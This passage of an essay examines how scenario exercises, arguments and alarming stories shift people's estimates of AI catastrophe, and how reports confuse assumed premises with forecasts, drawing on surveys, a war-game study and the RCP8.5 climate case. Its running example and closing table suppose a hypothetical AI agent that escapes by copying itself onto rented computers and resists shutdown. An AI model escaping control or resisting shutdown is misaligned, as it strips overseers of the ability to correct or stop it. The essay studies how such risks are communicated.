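The median answer moved from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range, which the researchers report as a rise from 50 to 70 percent. That makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median jumped 20 points when the middle answer crossed into the next range. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

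People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Learning could explain this, since newcomers have more to learn, but so could inflation, since repeated imagining raised belief only in events that people were unsure about. Participants whose probabilities rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign of genuine belief updating. Inflation could equally explain the added confidence, because people who treat a hypothesis as true tend to become more confident in it. The survey had no control group and no follow-up, so it can't distinguish learning from inflation.

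People answering the survey question also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers were conditional probabilities. Those who expected intervention to reduce the risk could have had much lower overall estimates. A newspaper that reported "Harvard audience sees 70 percent chance of AI catastrophe" would have left out this assumption.

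Written arguments had a much smaller effect in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which reports on informal polls of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their answers, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percent.

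Some of that movement was probably noise. People changed their answers more, in both directions, when they used a slider, perhaps because they couldn't remember their earlier number and land on it again. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and two of the real arguments were less effective than the control at raising estimates. In an earlier round, the arguments came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. An organiser who presents counterarguments at a debriefing might therefore reverse the exercise's effect without making anyone's estimate more accurate.

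The AI study that most resembles an exercise is a small pilot in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*. It involved 42 people from a Telegram channel connected with LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half first imagined being the US president and deciding whether to attack China, whose AI had begun rapidly improving itself. In this group, 38 percent authorised the strike. The whole group then estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next 100 years, and its estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than those of the other participants. For example, it put the chance of mutual inspections of AI laboratories at 28 percent, while the others put it at 23 percent.

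The experimenter didn't ask how likely the crisis itself was and had no estimates from before the scenario, so the pilot can't show whether the premise became more believable. But if the result holds up in a larger study, a scenario about conflict can raise people's estimates of cooperation. Organisers would then need to check for changes in other estimates as well as P(S).

Other researchers measured concern, which can rise while probability stays the same. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Its 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. All the stories increased concern. Stories about one identifiable victim increased it slightly more than stories with statistics, apparently because readers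 found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one that hadn't come from real news.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich report three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, and a control group saw none. The headlines raised ratings of AI's "capability" to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The researchers had asked how likely AI was to cause the problem *or be capable of* causing it, and they realised that this wording might mix up likelihood and impact. They later asked about the two separately, but their main results don't include the headlines' effect on the judged likelihood of an existential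 catastrophe.

Alarming material can also change opinions about safeguards. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), one group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, they thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether their views on humans losing control of AI had changed. The researchers asked different questions about testing and loss of control before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change. An organiser can avoid this by using the same wording both times.

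In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, which were not about AI risk, writing a personal story made a problem feel closer than reading an expert's story did. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations for cuts to science funding and 0.38 for a satellite attack. Support for related policies rose by 0.16 and 0.54 respectively. More people complained that the satellite story was implausible, with one calling it "a bit too doomsday to be believable", but support rose more in that experiment. An organiser shouldn't assume that a group is unaffected because some of its members scoff at the premise.

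The best comparison for the effect of playing comes from a study of a nuclear war game. In *Education from inside the bunker*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 141 students either to play Defcon, a bleak video game about nuclear war, for 60 to 75 minutes or to read news articles about nuclear warfare for 45 minutes. The students rated their agreement with 12 statements on a five-point scale before and after the session. Two of the statements closely resemble P(S) and P(F | S).

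| Average agreement | Game: before | Game: after | Articles: before | Articles: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There will be a nuclear war in the next 10 years | 2.88 | 2.76 | 2.92 | 3.15 |
| I would not survive a nuclear war | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.63 | 3.44 |

The readers came to expect nuclear war more, while the players, if anything, came to expect it less. The players became slightly more pessimistic about surviving one, and the readers became less pessimistic. The groups' changes differed by a statistically significant amount on both statements. This is some evidence against the view that playing through a disaster always makes it seem more likely, although the researchers tested 12 statements and the differences were small. The game the students played was also a video game, and no facilitator asked them to explain how the war began. The articles contained real news, so the readers may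 have had good reason to change their minds.

### How RCP8.5 became the expected future

Readers of a report can also mistake an assumption for a forecast, even if every participant knew the difference. A well-known example from climate research is RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who described it in 2011, assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest technological progress and no climate policy. It was the highest of four standard pathways. Their developers assigned them no probabilities and warned that they were not forecasts.

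Many researchers and journalists still came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it described what would happen unless governments acted. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading because RCP8.5 would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, and existing policies would lead to much less warming. They accepted using it to explore extreme risks, as long as researchers made clear that it was unlikely.

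Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario the same year in *PNAS*. They showed that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had closely matched RCP8.5 and argued that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Both sides could be right, because a scenario can match emissions for 15 years and still be an unlikely description of 2100. But a reader who sees only the label "business as usual" can't tell which period it suits.

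The same could easily happen with an AI exercise. A report says that *if* an agent escaped, players saw a 60 percent chance that the authorities would fail to shut it down. A briefing paper copies the number correctly but drops the condition, leaving "a 60 percent chance of failure". A speech then repeats the same number as the chance of losing control of AI.

Climate researchers had already argued over whether probabilities would prevent such misreadings. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was. The following year, the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* that policymakers need probabilities to decide how serious a threat is, and that if the experts didn't provide any, users would make up their own.

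Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied that scientists can estimate probabilities for natural systems by measuring them repeatedly, but that future emissions depend on what societies choose to do. They feared that experts would invent numbers that concealed how uncertain the future was.

Schneider was right about the users, who gave RCP8.5 a likelihood that its developers had not given it. Investors likewise decided for themselves which climate scenarios were most probable. Warning people that a scenario is not a forecast is evidently not enough. But Grübler and Nakicenovic also had a point. A single figure for an unprecedented event can look far more reliable than it is, and people may keep quoting it for years after the evidence has changed.

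An organiser can respect both arguments by publishing a range for P(S), with the date and a description of who gave it, including whether they had played. If nobody has estimated P(S), the organiser should state this with each finding that depends on the premise.

### How organisers and publicists describe a scenario

Smith and colleagues caution in the body of their report on Robot Insurgency that artificial general intelligence "remains hypothetical" and that it is unclear how a loss of control might occur. They chose to examine that risk because people often describe its potential size as very large, a reason based on severity rather than likelihood. But they also introduce each scenario as "a signpost on a path to a transformative AI future", which a hurried reader could take for a prediction.

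RAND's web summary leaves out the word "hypothetical". In it, Smith and colleagues offer an "initial view" of issues policymakers may face in a similar event, but they don't say how likely such an event is. People who read only the summary learn that players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but not that the researchers were unsure what form the danger would take.

The AI Futures Project defends the premise of its game as likely. On the AI 2027 website, the organisers explain why the game starts after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, and that no company is likely to become secure enough to stop China in the near future. Readers can dispute these claims, which is an advantage over a premise with no stated likelihood. But players who hear them before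 the game may find it harder to form independent estimates.

Wording can also change between a study and its publicity. The University of Zurich publicized the Zurich headline experiments in a press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, with a picture caption that reads "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival." Hoes and Gilardi had asked online participants in the United States and Britain to rate various outcomes on AI's capability to cause them, their likelihood and their impact. Participants rated existential risks lower on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. The caption replaces these separate ratings with the single word "fear" and refers to the participants as "we".

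An exercise report has the same weakness, because readers can easily lump P(S), P(F | S) and the severity of an escape together as "the danger". Organisers can make this less likely by writing the press summary themselves and stating each finding in the same sentence as the assumption it depends on.

### Wording that keeps the parts separate

A good report states what the players assumed, what they found and how likely the premise is, and makes clear where each statement came from. Before publishing, the organiser can show the summary to someone who wasn't there and ask how likely an escape is. If the reader answers "60 percent", the summary needs rewriting.

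The examples below use invented results from the running example. Somebody will probably quote one sentence without the rest, so each sentence in the right-hand column should be accurate by itself.

| Part of the report | Faulty wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Government would lose control of escaped AI | Testing the response to an assumed AI escape |
| Premise | An AI agent copies itself onto rented computers, as experts have long feared. | We told players to assume that an AI agent had copied itself onto rented computers. We chose this event to test the shutdown, not because we expect it. |
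| Finding | The authorities are powerless to stop a rogue AI. | Players could not identify an agency with clear power to make a cloud company cut off a customer at night. Government lawyers later confirmed that there is none. |
| P(F \| S) | Experts see a 60 percent chance of failure. | The 12 players' median estimate was that, if an agent escaped, the authorities would have a 60 percent chance of failing to shut it down within 48 hours. |
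| P(S) | After the exercise, players thought an escape four times as likely. | In December 2026, five forecasters who had not played put the chance of an escape within three years at 1 to 5 percent. The exercise did not test this estimate. |
| P(F) | The country therefore faces a 60 percent risk. | Combining the forecasters' range with the players' estimate gives a 0.6 to 3 percent chance that an agent escapes within three years and the authorities fail to shut it down within 48 hours. |
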